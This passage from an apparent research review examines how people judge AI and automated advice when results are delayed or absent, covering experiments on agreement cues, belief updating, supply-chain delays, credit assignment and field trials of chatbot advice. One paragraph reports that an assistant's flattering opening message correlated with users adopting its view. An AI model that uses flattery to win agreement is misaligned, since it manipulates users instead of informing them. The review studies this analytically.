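Earlier research on human advisers had more hopeful results. In a study that Jones and colleagues discuss, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them an adviser's best guess and a range. People learned to tell better advisers from worse ones without seeing the right dates. The advice itself contained several clues. A range from 1100 to 2020 suggests that the adviser has little idea. An adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, while a guess of 1778 is close enough to help the listener remember the date.

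Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that participants came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Confident agreement is another clue to which advisers are good, as long as people's own answers tend to be right, because two people who are both usually right will usually agree.

Jones and colleagues had removed this clue. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong, and had the assistant agree with the participant on exactly two, so every assistant, helpful or not, agreed equally often. Bad advice was also harder to spot in their two-option format than when the answer is a date, because neither option looks as absurd as 1450 and the assistant could explain away an implausible answer.

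A little arithmetic shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on two-option questions, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 68% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 56%. The 20-point difference in the advisers' accuracy therefore becomes a 12-point difference in how often the person agrees with them. By the same method as before, an ideal learner who knows *h* would need about 98 recommendations to be 95% sure of having the better adviser. That is three times the 32 needed with clear outcomes, but only a quarter of the 390 needed when luck obscures them. The learner also does not have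 to wait for any results.

If *h* is 50%, however, the chance of agreement is 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy, so no number of recommendations will help people judge the adviser. Jones and colleagues created this situation, so their results are compatible with the earlier ones. People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, but only when their own answers are better than guesses.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

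People seem to use agreement in this way with AI. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) is about uses such as college admissions and long-term investment, where it can take years to see how well a model performs. In three experiments, Lu and Yin asked people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After making a prediction, each person saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

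A pilot study with 315 people identified cases that most people felt sure about and recorded their predictions. In the first experiment, Lu and Yin used 20 of these cases and built three models that matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants did not learn how accurate the models were. On ten further cases, they relied more on a model the more often it had agreed with them.

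The second experiment was the same, except that halfway through people learned the model's overall accuracy so far, which was either 50% or 80%. After seeing this single figure, people mostly based their reliance on it, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer made much difference. This is encouraging for advice with slow results, because a developer or regulator can sometimes supply such a figure from other people's cases.

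In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. If people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on another such case lowered their reliance on it. The disagreement made no difference if they had agreed with the model mainly on cases where they were guessing.

Evidence from a different task is weaker. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, and the researchers switched between two real models of equal overall accuracy so that the algorithm matched the participant's prediction on nine, five or one of these ten. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much people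 relied on the algorithm later. Without feedback, people who had agreed with it on five hard cases were 9 percentage points more likely to switch to its prediction than those who had agreed on one, but this could be chance. Agreement on nine cases did not raise reliance further.

The two studies probably differ because they used different kinds of cases. Lu and Yin used cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues deliberately used uncertain ones, on which participants were right only 45% of the time. At that level of skill, agreement with the algorithm is almost no evidence of its accuracy, so participants who ignored the agreement were behaving sensibly. But without feedback, participants whose predictions the algorithm had matched more often became more confident in their own ability, although they had no evidence that they were right. This effect disappeared when participants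 received feedback.

Both studies used narrow prediction models from before chat assistants became common, so their evidence about AI is dated. But they examined a habit of users, who judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This habit carries a risk that the formula leaves out, because the formula assumes that the person and the adviser make independent mistakes. If a model shares a user's biases, it will agree with the user most of the time and look excellent, while a model that could correct those biases will look poor. Lu and Yin warn of this pattern of over-reliance and under-reliance. An assistant that only repeated the user's opinion would pass the agreement test perfectly while adding no information.

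Chat assistants can also be agreeable in tone while disagreeing with the user. Jones and colleagues analysed their transcripts and found that when the assistant's opening message contained flattery, the odds that the participant would come to accept its view were about 2.5 times as high. This is only a correlation, and an experiment would have to assign flattery at random to show that it persuades people.

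### Judging financial advice by its style

People without results or strong opinions of their own can still judge the advice itself. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested which features of advice people respond to in personal finance, where results are often slow and uncertain. They wrote eight scenarios, on subjects such as emergency savings, graduate education and long-term investing. For each, they prepared advice in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a certified financial planner and the chatty style of an online community. All three versions made the same recommendation using the same numbers and core reasoning. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice, which carried a true source label, a false one or none.

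Since the recommendation was the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from something else. People found the planner's style clearer, better reasoned and more fitting than the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation, and worried less that it might be harmful or misleading. The community style also beat the AI style on these measures, though people thought its source less knowledgeable. (The versions did not match perfectly. Independent readers noticed possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly anecdotes in the community version.)

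Labelling the source as an expert raised its perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations. The effects of style and label were mostly additive, which suggests that a false expert label works about as well as a true one. An AI can easily adopt a planner's tone, so neither cue is much use for telling good advice from bad unless someone enforces accurate labelling.

Kapadia and colleagues also varied the decisions. In half the scenarios, the outcome depended heavily on unpredictable future events such as market movements. This dependence is what makes advice hardest to verify. People rated the advice in these scenarios as acknowledging risk more fully, but they were hardly more worried about being harmed or misled by it. They did worry more when the stakes were high, and less when they could compare the recommendation with an established financial principle.

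That finding is only suggestive, because each combination of features appeared in just one scenario. Advice about travel insurance differs from advice about graduate school in many ways besides uncertainty. Participants also had no money at stake, since they were judging what a fictional person should do and saying whether they would feel comfortable following the advice.

Participants' ratings of the advice's quality and trustworthiness, together with their other ratings and the experimental conditions, accounted for 83% of the variation in how willing they were to follow it. The style, labels and type of decision alone accounted for no more than 15%. But participants gave all these ratings on the same page, so the 83% may partly reflect people answering similar questions in similar ways.

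### Feedback changes reliance more than accuracy

People respond to feedback, but it does not always improve their decisions. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback with explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated the chance that couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. After seeing the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time, they could revise their estimate. Some received charts showing which factors influenced the model's predictions, some learned what each couple had actually decided, some received both and some neither. The model is from the same earlier generation as those Lu and Yin used.

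The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a person starts at 40%, the AI estimates 70% and the person moves to 55%, the weight is 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, for example to 85%. A negative weight means they moved away from the AI's estimate.

Feedback raised the average weight people gave the advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and had no significant effect on accuracy in the other.

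The likely reason is that feedback made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people gave its next prediction less weight, and their next error tended to be larger. These analyses were exploratory, but they are consistent with people reacting to luck, for example when a couple declines a second date that the AI gave a 70% chance. People also see only yes-or-no outcomes, which may tempt them to make more extreme predictions.

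Feedback can also lower reliance. In the rearrest study, among participants with whom the algorithm had mostly disagreed, those who had seen outcomes went on to make the same prediction as the algorithm in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for those who had not. Fogliato and colleagues had expected a drop, and their choice of cases helps to explain its size. The two models gave opposite predictions on every hard case, so one of them was always wrong. Hard cases made up two thirds of the total, and on these, people with feedback saw an adviser that was right only about half the time. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, the AI was usually better than the participants. People in both studies changed their reliance in the direction that the evidence they saw supported, even if the hard cases made the algorithm look worse than it was.

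### Outcome bias

A person shows *outcome bias* if they judge the same decision to be worse when it happens to turn out badly. This could be a serious problem when results come late, because by then the outcome may be the only evidence people have. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, looked for outcome bias in people's moment-to-moment trust in a simple automated aid. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then faced 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

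The most relevant comparison is among people who chose correctly at first and then received a wrong recommendation. Their trust fell by 3.7 points on average if they kept their choice and got the pair right, and by 5.0 points if they switched and got it wrong. The aid had made the same error in both cases, but people lost less trust in it when the error did no harm. Yang and colleagues found no similar effect for correct recommendations. When people had first chosen wrongly and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and by 1.6 if they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

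This is weaker evidence of outcome bias than it may appear. The classic demonstrations keep the decision the same and vary only luck, whereas here the outcome varied because some people took the bad advice and others did not. Someone who gave up a correct answer because of the aid may have learned something real about how easily it misleads them. The difference was also only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. A better test for delayed advice would hold the recommendation and the person's response constant and vary the outcome by chance.

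In the same experiment, trust fell by roughly 4 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by less than 2 after a correct one. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because the aid was right 70% to 90% of the time, which made its failures rarer and more informative than its successes. An ideal learner who believes that an aid is right 80% of the time should lower that estimate about four times as much after a failure as they would raise it after a success.

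### How far beliefs move

To judge whether people learn too slowly, researchers need a standard for how fast they should learn. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) supplied one in an experiment with 240 people. Each person worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images, in varying order, and could either answer each one themselves or let an AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. After every decision, people saw whether the AI was right and rated how likely they thought it was to be right next time, on a scale from 0 to 100.

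The standard comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a person starts with the belief that the AI is right with probability *p*, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, their estimate should be

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *p* = 80% and *S* = 10, one wrong answer should lower the estimate from 80% to about 73%, and one correct answer should raise it to about 82%. Biswas and colleagues worked out *S* for many participants by asking them in advance what they would believe after one correct or one wrong answer. They could then compare each participant with a standard based on his or her own starting point.

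On average, people adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. They also carried part of these estimates over from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on images. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next 3 to 4 points higher. With multipurpose assistants, people may therefore extend trust from tasks where they can check the answer to tasks where they cannot.

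An average belief update of half the correct size could mean that everyone updates half as much as they should, or that people often do not update at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that after 67.3% of decisions, the stated belief did not change by even one point. When beliefs did change, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required.

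They caution against concluding that people ignored two thirds of the feedback. A person's belief can shift slightly without their bothering to move the slider, and someone who thinks in round numbers will report only larger changes. Judging by the formula, this could explain a good part of the result. In the example above, a correct answer should raise the estimate by only about 2 points, and later ones by less as evidence accumulates, so a person who moves the slider in steps of five would be right to leave it alone. The 95% figure also doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because it excludes every time they should have moved the slider but didn't.

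Some of the unchanged reports probably reflected unchanged beliefs. People who reported the same estimate of the AI's accuracy throughout all 30 decisions started and finished about 30 points from its true accuracy. Everyone else started about as far off but finished 21 points away, although both groups had seen equally surprising feedback. The reanalysis did not model beliefs and choices together, so it cannot show whether people whose reports stayed the same still changed their behaviour.

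The formula also suggests that following an assistant after four errors, as some participants did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, was more reasonable than it looks. Someone who starts at 80%, with *S* = 10, and then sees four wrong answers in a row should still think the assistant has an 8/14, or 57%, chance of being right next time, and these participants were nearly guessing on the fifth question themselves. Firm expectations can make sense if they come from long experience with similar assistants. But a user who holds them will need many bad results to change their mind, and those may take years to arrive when results are slow.

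### Feedback at once or not at all

None of these experiments varied how long people had to wait for feedback. Participants either learned the result within moments or did not learn it during the task. The groups without feedback can represent the period before the first result arrives, which may include every important decision when the advice is about careers or investments. But the experiments cannot show how people respond when a late result comes.

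Unlike an ideal learner, who remembers exactly which recommendation a late result belongs to, real people may forget what the AI advised or how sure they felt, or remember both differently once they know the outcome. A late result might then change their beliefs half as much as a prompt one, or hardly at all, and experiments that compare immediate feedback with none do not show which.

The experiments with feedback also removed most of the other obstacles to judging advice. When a question has two options, the right answer shows how both would have turned out. In the experiments by Jones, Biswas and their colleagues, people saw whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its advice. Each question stood alone, so nobody had to work out which of several decisions had caused the result. Luck played a substantial part only in predicting dates and rearrests. Even under these conditions,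 people's stated beliefs moved too little on average, and better feedback did not reliably make them more accurate.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving everyone the same advice and the same results, but making some people wait an hour for the results, some a day and some a month. If they also varied how much luck affected the results, they could check whether luck slows people's learning more than delay does, as it does for an ideal learner.

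## Experiments in which results follow a series of decisions

When a result comes only after a series of decisions, people have to work out which decision caused it. Psychologists and management researchers had studied this problem for decades before anyone added AI advisers to the experiments. They used simulated supply chains, forest fires and other systems that respond to decisions after a delay.

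### A supply chain with slow deliveries

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed the "beer game", an MIT board game that introduces management students to economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, except for the factory player, who decides how much to brew. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar, and the team tries to keep total costs low. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Consumer demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8 and stays there.

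Sterman reported on 44 people in 11 games. Their stocks ran out and then piled up. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although consumers never bought more than 8. Team costs averaged ten times those of a benchmark, in which simulated players followed a simple ordering rule. (The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by finding which ones worked best in this very game.)

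The players' main mistake was to neglect beer that they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions to estimate how much weight the player gave to these outstanding orders. The average was 0.34, where 1 means counting them in full. For example, a player who is 12 cases short and has already ordered 9 extra cases needs only 3 more. At a weight of 0.34, the player acts as if about 9 more were needed (12 − 0.34 × 9).

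After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what consumers had bought. Most drew a curve that rose steeply and then fell, and blamed consumers for swings that the players' own orders had caused. Someone following an AI's advice could similarly react too soon to a slow result and later blame the advice for the effects of that reaction.

### Delays that people can and cannot see

*Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, by Brehmer and Elg, distinguishes three kinds of delay. *Dead time* is the time before a system starts to respond to a decision, a *time constant* is the time the decision needs to take effect, and an *information delay* is the time between the effect and the moment the decision maker learns of it. All three look the same to someone who is waiting. A patient who feels no better after a week on a new drug cannot tell whether the drug is working slowly or hasn't started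 working, and a test that lags behind the illness may hide an improvement that has already happened.

Brehmer and others studied these delays with a computer game in which the player sends fire-fighting units to forest fires. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise the earlier results in *Achieving what cannot be done*. Players coped with the units' travel time, which they could see on the screen, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer.

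Even when delays were visible, players seemed to cope by using a rule of thumb. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students nearby fires that needed one unit and distant fires that needed four, because the distant fires would spread while the units travelled. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved their units around the map before any fire broke out. In a second experiment, 40 students had to leave their units in place until a fire started. These students sent similar numbers to both kinds of fire and lost their base in about 11% of rounds, compared with under 1% in the first experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

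Brehmer and Elg had 46 students decide how many units to send to each of 60 fires. After every mistake, the program showed the right response and simulated the fire's course. Despite this feedback, the students did not learn to allow for the travel time, and instead tended to send more units than necessary. This strategy works when there are units to spare, but doubling every patient's dose as a precaution could harm them.

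### Mixed evidence on the length of the delay

The beer game and the fire experiments show that people do badly in systems with delays, but such systems are also complicated in other ways. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the task the same.

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had players adjust a simulated company's production over 30 rounds to keep its inventory on target, while production also affected sales either at once or after two or four rounds. Diehl scored each game by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the player's actual cost. Where production affected sales, the average scores were 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-round delay and 0.53 with a four-round delay, differences that could easily be due to chance. Scores were lower when production affected sales more strongly, whether it raised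 or lowered sales.

Only nine people completed this experiment, so it could have missed a moderate effect of delay. Diehl also told players the length of the delay in each game, which people who act on an AI's advice seldom know. *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* found that performance in a similar inventory task got worse as the delay grew. Players improved with repetition, but there was some evidence that delay kept them from applying what they had learned to other versions of the game.

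Researchers also disagree about how much practice helps. Fu and Gonzalez found that people became significantly better at the beer game after playing it repeatedly. But in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, where people managed a new product in a simulated market, experience did not reduce the harm done by complex feedback.

### Two ways to share out credit

A person who learns from delayed results needs some way to divide the credit for them among earlier decisions. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) compared people with computer models that used different rules for dividing credit.

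Suppose someone makes three moves, of which only the last brings a reward, worth 10 points. Under *equal credit*, the learner waits for the result and then credits each move with 10. Under *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method for training AI, the learner keeps an estimate of what each move is worth and corrects it as soon as the next move comes into view:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for next move − old estimate).

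Here α sets the speed of learning. The full method can also give later rewards less weight, which this example ignores. Let α be 0.5, and let all the estimates start at 0. On the first try, the first two moves bring no reward and lead to moves with an estimate of 0, so their estimates stay at 0. The third move's estimate rises to 5, halfway to 10. On the second try, the second move's estimate rises because it leads to a move with an estimate of 5. The first move's estimate stays at 0 until the third try.

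| Credit for each move | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit, after one try | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal difference, after one try | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Temporal difference, after two tries | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Temporal difference, after three tries | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |

Equal credit is faster but cannot distinguish useful moves from wasted ones. If the second move was a detour, it still receives 10, and the learner will probably repeat it. A temporal-difference learner takes longer, but if each move carries a small penalty, it eventually assigns a higher value to the direct route.

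Nguyen and colleagues had people search an 11-by-11 grid for the most valuable of four hidden targets. Each person had 40 tries at the same grid, with up to 31 moves per try and a small penalty for each move. In "simple" grids, the best target was one step further away than the nearest other target, and in "complex" grids it was four steps further. In the first experiment, 206 people could see the outline of the grid and their position in it. In the second, 194 people saw only their current coordinates and the result of their last move. The models played the same grids.

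The main conclusion was that equal credit matched human behaviour better than temporal-difference learning did. This is true of the early tries. People soon found targets, as did the equal-credit model, while the temporal-difference models retraced their steps and often found nothing. The averages over all 40 tries tell against the conclusion, as these results from the first experiment show. (The last column is for the version that differed from the equal-credit model mainly in its credit rule.)

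| Share of tries | People | Equal credit | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached best target, simple grids | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Reached best target, complex grids | 48% | 73% | 62% |
| Took shortest path to it, simple grids | 66% | 14% | 49% |
| Took shortest path to it, complex grids | 43% | 37% | 44% |

The temporal-difference model is closer to people in all four rows, and it was also closer on three of the four measures in the second experiment. The equal-credit model rarely found the shortest path because, once it reached a target, it ignored the penalty for the moves that had led there, which people clearly took into account.

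People's early success may also have had little to do with how they assigned credit. They tended to walk in straight lines and avoid places they had already visited, and in the simple grids a straight line led to the best target. The models had no such habits. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may begin by giving every move roughly equal credit because at first they cannot tell which moves mattered. If people do the same with advice, a good final result will improve their opinion of every recommendation that came before it, including the bad ones. The experiment did not test this because it had no adviser.

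In the complex grids of the second experiment, people also ended 30% of their tries at the nearest lesser target, compared with 6% for the temporal-difference models. Reaching any target ended the try, so these people collected a moderate reward and learned nothing more about the better one. Similarly, a user who ignores an AI's advice and gets a respectable result may not find out whether the advice would have led to a better one.

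### Two advisers in a naval battle

Parakh and Feigh added AI advisers to a task with delayed results. In their game, the player commands an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against a computer-controlled enemy. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many aircraft to launch to defend the carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's carrier. One AI recommends a number for defence and another a number for offence, and the player has 30 seconds to choose. An aircraft lasts at most two minutes and cannot fly again, so a player who launches all five at once has none left for later decisions. The score depends on how much damage each carrier suffers.

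The advisers had trained without human players, and neither gave the best advice. The defence adviser favoured launching several aircraft as soon as enemies appeared, but players scored higher if they launched defenders late and gradually. The offence adviser favoured attacking early. According to Parakh and Feigh, attack timing affected the score less than defence timing did, so a player who followed both advisers and lost should mainly have overruled the defence adviser.

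Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each played six games that counted. The researchers labelled every game by how the player had divided the aircraft between attack and defence. If the division was balanced, they also labelled the timing of the attack and of the defence. They then compared each game with the player's next one to see what changed after a good result (a displayed score of at least 1) or a bad one (a displayed score of 0).

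Parakh and Feigh report that after bad results, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game but defended as before. Such changes were less common after good results. The researchers conclude that players corrected the wrong part of their play because the result came only after many decisions involving both advisers, and they call this biased error attribution.

Three sets of tests support their account:

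- **Changes of overall strategy.** How often players changed strategy depended on the combination of their previous strategy and its result (χ² = 11.85, p = 0.008). After bad results, the counts were higher for players who had concentrated on attack (p = 0.045) or launched their defenders at once and together (p = 0.011) than for players who had concentrated on defence.
- **Direction of the change.** After scores of −4 or worse, players moved further towards defence than after scores of 4 or better (p = 0.043). With cutoffs of −1 and 1, the difference could be chance (p = 0.135).
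- **Timing of the attack.** Among players who kept the same defensive strategy, the counts again depended on the combination of earlier timing and result (χ² = 9.18, p = 0.002). A wider analysis, which let the timing of defence vary, gave a similar answer (χ² = 8.01, p = 0.005).

The tests on the timing of the attack matter most for the conclusion, but they may not measure changes at all. The coefficients and standard errors that Parakh and Feigh published for the narrower test imply these totals, which are enough to reproduce the reported χ² of 9.18:

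| Timing of attack in the earlier game | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

The coefficients also imply that each total combines two separate counts, presumably one of players who kept their timing in the next game and one of players who changed it. If so, the test shows only that early attacks coincided with bad results more often than late attacks did. It does not show that players changed their timing more often after a bad result.

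This reading would also weaken the claim that players corrected the wrong thing. Of the 15 games with an early attack, 11 ended badly, compared with 2 of the 12 with a late attack. The wider analysis implies a similar pattern, in which 16 of 24 early attacks and 6 of 23 late ones ended badly. Attacking later may therefore have been a sensible response to losing. These figures cannot settle the matter, because the games differed in difficulty and players chose their own timing, but they make it hard to treat a later attack as a clear mistake.

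Other features of the design leave room for doubt. The tests treat pairs of games as independent even though the same person could contribute up to five. The researchers acknowledge that they assigned the strategy labels themselves and identified the best strategy from the games they were analysing. An easier game always followed a hard one, so players who lost a hard game then faced a different situation that may have called for different timing. The advisers in the easiest games were deliberately undertrained, so the quality of the advice also changed from game to game.

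The analysis also did not measure blame directly. After each game, players rated their trust in each adviser and said whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but Parakh and Feigh have not analysed these answers. A player who delays an attack may blame the offence adviser or may want to keep some aircraft in reserve. The ratings could help distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of delay, because no group learned the effect of each decision immediately. Players could see a running score, so they had some feedback before the end. Everyone had two advisers and 30 seconds to decide, so any confusion about causes might come from the number of advisers or the time pressure. The results are best taken as a reason to run a larger experiment that varies delay, the number of advisers and time pressure separately.

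Other recent experiments with AI do not test the effect of delaying results. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) was designed to mirror workplaces where feedback is absent or arrives much later, but its participants received no feedback on any of their eight decisions. Biswas and colleagues showed people the right answer after every decision. Researchers have also tested giving people tips in a kitchen-management game and restricting their choices in a wildfire game. Both games involve a series of decisions, but the experiments study how to help people decide and do not vary how long they wait for results.

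### Teammates whose moves look bad

A person watching an AI make a series of moves may judge each one long before the final result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) studied such judgements in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build stacks of cards in the right order. Players cannot see their own cards and may communicate only through a limited number of hints. The AI is a partner that makes its own moves, so the human cannot reject them as they could reject advice.

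Each of the 241 participants played four games with one of eight AIs and four with another. After each set of four, they rated the AI on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers combined these answers into a teamwork rating. The team's average score correlated only weakly with this rating (0.35). Without one AI that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, which means that the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Among the remaining seven AIs, how varied an AI's moves were in games without people predicted the ratings somewhat better (0.30), but with so few AIs, many differences between them could explain this.

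People did react to visible blunders. They gave lower ratings to AIs that more often discarded cards that their information showed were playable. Siu and colleagues calculate that an increase of one percentage point in these discards is associated with a rating 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. But the AIs other than the random player differed by only about half a percentage point, so the 9-point drop is an extrapolation. Participants could also press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the AI's information had shown that the card could not be played.

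From these findings, Siu and colleagues suggest that a good move may also damage trust if it looks bad in the short run. They cite AlphaGo's 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later saw as the key to its win. This is plausible, but the blunders counted in the experiment were moves that the researchers had classed as bad, and they did not test whether people also objected to moves that paid off later. The button data might contain some evidence, because 57% of the presses after a played card, and 87% of those after a discard, were about moves other than these blunders. Some of those may have been good moves that the human partner did not understand.

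If the suggestion is right, developers face a difficult choice. Siu and colleagues propose either training AIs to avoid moves that look bad or explaining such moves to the human partner beforehand. Avoiding them could make the AI more popular but less useful. In the earlier two-step example, an AI trained this way would recommend A even to users for whom B was better. Explaining B in advance would preserve its advantage, but only if the user accepted the explanation before seeing any result.

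## Field trials and records of real use

In laboratory experiments, even delayed results usually arrive within the session. In field trials, people act on advice in their own lives or businesses and report back weeks later. Usage records show how people treat AI answers when no researcher has given them a task. Both are closer to the situations where delayed verifiability is a problem, but nobody has a set of known correct answers to check the advice against.

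### Three weeks after talking to a chatbot

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports what 2,302 people did after a single conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most widely used. The participants were broadly representative of UK adults. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation. People in eight groups discussed a problem of their own, while those in the ninth, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. The eight groups covered every combination of three conditions: whether the researchers told the model to emphasise safety, whether they told it to give specific, actionable advice,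 and whether it could see the person's details and earlier answers.

Participants filled in ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and work before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. About 95% of participants attended the last session, where they also said whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better.

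Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Letting the model see personal details raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no clear difference. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain over the control group. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which could be due to chance, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting levels.

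This result limits how much good the personal advice can have done, but the limit depends on what the hobby advice did. At follow-up, the plausible range for the difference between the groups ran from 0.07 in favour of the control group to 0.04 in favour of personal advice. If the hobby advice did nothing for well-being and the conversations themselves had no lasting effect, the average benefit to the roughly three quarters of people who followed the personal advice was at most about 0.05 (0.04/0.756). But if the hobby advice was just as good for people who followed it, the groups differed only in the share of people who followed some advice, which was 16 percentage points higher among those who had discussed a personal problem. Even a benefit of 0.11 for each follower would then produce a difference of less than 0.02 between the groups, which this trial could not have detected.

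Well-being improved by 0.11 more among people who followed personal advice than among those who did not. In the control group, the same difference was 0.17. Neither difference shows that the advice worked, because people who were ready to make a change in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A third group that had no conversation would have helped separate these explanations.

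The participants' own ratings have a similar weakness. People who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The difference was the same for advice about hobbies. Participants gave these ratings in hindsight, but they could not see how the past three weeks would have gone had they chosen differently. Someone who took up running on the chatbot's suggestion and now sleeps better cannot know whether a quieter month at work would have had the same effect.

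Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted how many participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse. The rates were about 6–8% and similar in every group. These rates suggest that there were no large differences in harm between the groups, but they cannot identify a person whom one bad suggestion hurt.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice, more than 60% of the time. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice they got. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. The figures alone don't show this, because calibrated reliance depends on whether the advice is better than the person's own judgement, and good advice is worth following when the stakes are high. To find miscalibration, the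 researchers would have needed to know how good each recommendation was. They did check for unsafe advice, which they found in 0.09% of the model's messages and replaced before anyone saw it, but safe advice can still be worse than the person's own judgement.

The main measure also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and "followed" could cover anything from one early night to a new job. Two or three weeks is long enough to judge advice about sleep but hardly long enough to judge advice about a career. The study covered one conversation with a model released in May 2024, so it provides little evidence about people who consult a newer assistant every day.

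### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

Revenue and profit are easier to interpret than well-being, although they depend on luck and on many other decisions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly gave 322 owners a business assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to standard training guides, which earlier research suggested would have almost no effect. Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the experiment and four in the two months after it began.

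The researchers detected no average effect. But they had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median, and the effect differed between these two groups. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse, while high performers may have gained over 15%. The evidence is stronger for the harm (p = 0.02) than for the benefit (p = 0.09), after correcting for the number of tests.

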